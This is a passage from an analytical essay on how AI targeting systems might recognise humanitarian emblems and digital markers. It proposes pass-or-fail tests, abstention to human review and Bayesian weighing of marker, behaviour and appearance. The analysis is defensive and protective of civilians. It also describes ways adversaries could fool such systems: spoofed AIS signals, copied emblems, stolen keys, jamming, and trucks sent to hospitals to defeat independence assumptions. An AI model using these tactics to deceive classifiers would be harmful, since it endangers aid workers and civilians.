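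Suppose 1% of listed sites change their use each month and nobody updates the list. After one month, 1% of the entries are wrong, and after five years about 45% are. A system that gives a five-year-old entry the same confidence as a month-old one is badly calibrated. Each entry needs the date of its last check, and the system should abstain when an old entry conflicts with a recent picture. A moving van's recorded position can be out of date within a minute.

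Transponders avoid some of this delay because they broadcast continuously. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to report their identity and position, and Hinck and colleagues suggest adding protective information to signals like these. But ordinary AIS messages carry no signature, so a transmitter can broadcast a false name or position. An enemy can also record and copy a code that never changes, just as it can copy a painted cross.

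### Pass-or-fail tests for targeting systems

New emblems will take years to introduce, but developers could test now whether targeting systems recognise the existing ones. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) notes that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers. Current models seem to learn mainly from military targets and may treat emblems as background. Aid workers can also resemble soldiers to a computer, since they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and keep in regular radio contact.

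The article proposes that a system should fail its test if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would also have to confirm that its developers had tested it for the aid groups and civilian conditions in the area. Many aid groups use their own logos instead of a red cross, so a system that passed in one country might miss the logos common in another. The article also proposes that the ICRC set up a group to develop training data and standards.

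The article concedes that enemies may misuse emblems or tamper with training data. It answers that one side's crimes don't permit the other to attack indiscriminately or stop protecting civilians. This is legally correct, but it doesn't resolve the compliance paradox, because a system that passed perfectly would never recommend striking a disguised truck.

Abstention makes the proposal more workable because the system can pass the test without labeling the van "protected". It only has to avoid recommending a strike, which it can do by sending the van to review. A system that never recommended a strike would also pass, so testers should report its coverage on ordinary military targets too. The tests should include dirty and half-hidden emblems, infrared footage, and emblems altered to fool a classifier.

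### Valid markers and missing markers

Even an unforgeable marker shows only that somebody with the right key issued it. A crew can load ammunition into a real ambulance without invalidating the marker's signature. Fainchtein and colleagues discuss a similar problem with diplomatic bags, which smugglers have used to carry drugs. A digital emblem can help customs officers confirm that a bag is genuine, but it doesn't show what is inside or whether anyone has tampered with it.

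Most civilians will have no marker. The ICRC's digital emblem is for medical and humanitarian services, and a family fleeing in its own car has no reason to own a transmitter or a certificate. Medics may also lack a marker because their equipment has broken, they have borrowed a van, or they have switched off the signal to avoid attack.

Once most ambulances have markers, treating silence as suspicious can lead an army to attack the ambulances that don't reply. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 vans with red crosses are disguised military trucks, and that 99% of the ambulances and 2% of the trucks give a valid reply. That leaves 7 ambulances and 294 trucks silent, so about 98% of the silent vans are military. With the penalties in the earlier decision model, an army without review would attack vans with red crosses once more than about 91% of them were military, so it would attack all the silent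 ones, including the 7 ambulances.

An enemy who wanted to discredit that army could jam the signals. None of the 1,000 vans would then reply, and the army would attack 700 ambulances. A missing reply should therefore leave the estimate unchanged, however common markers become. The legal presumption of civilian status also supports this, since it doesn't require civilians to prove their status.

### Combining marker, behaviour and appearance

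A system can still use a valid reply to avoid needless reviews. Appearance gives the starting estimate. Suppose again that 30% of the vans that look like ambulances are disguised trucks. This time, only 40% of real ambulances and 2% of disguised trucks give a valid reply. Real ambulances are 20 times as likely to give one, so a valid reply divides the odds that the van is a disguised truck by 20.

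A van's behaviour can raise or lower the estimated probability that it is disguised. If 60% of ambulances and 10% of disguised trucks stop at a hospital while the drone is watching, a stop there divides the odds of disguise by six. If 1% of ambulances and 40% of disguised trucks stop at an ammunition depot, a stop there multiplies those odds by 40. The table uses the decision model's thresholds, which favour treating a van as protected when the probability of disguise is below 10% and reviewing it when the probability is between 10% and 99%.

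| Marker | Behaviour | Chance that the van is military | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reply | Nothing useful seen | 30% | Review |
| No reply | Stops at a hospital | 7% | Treat as protected |
| No reply | Stops at an ammunition depot | 94% | Review |
| Valid reply | Nothing useful seen | 2% | Treat as protected |
| Valid reply | Stops at an ammunition depot | 46% | Review |

The marker doesn't override other evidence. A van with a valid reply still goes to review if it visits the depot, and one that doesn't reply can still count as protected. No case in the table justifies attacking without review. The reviewer could call the organisation that issued the marker or wait to see the van being unloaded.

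Using the marker this way reduces the average loss if nothing useful is known about behaviour. Of 1,000 vans, 280 ambulances and 6 trucks give valid replies and pass without review. The 6 trucks add 60 to the loss and reviewing the other 714 vans adds 714, for a total of 774. Reviewing every van would give a loss of 1,000.

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are independent given the van's true status, but an enemy can make that assumption false. Suppose a van gives a valid reply and stops at a hospital. Treating the clues as independent gives a 0.4% chance that it is military. If the enemy sends every truck with a stolen marker to a hospital, the true chance is about 3%. The van would still count as protected, but the system would have underestimated the chance that it is military almost tenfold.

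The enemy can also steal more keys or put valid markers on its own trucks. With these figures, once more than about 10% of disguised trucks can give a valid reply, the reply alone no longer justifies skipping review. To detect this, the army would have to keep inspecting a random sample of the vans that pass the check.
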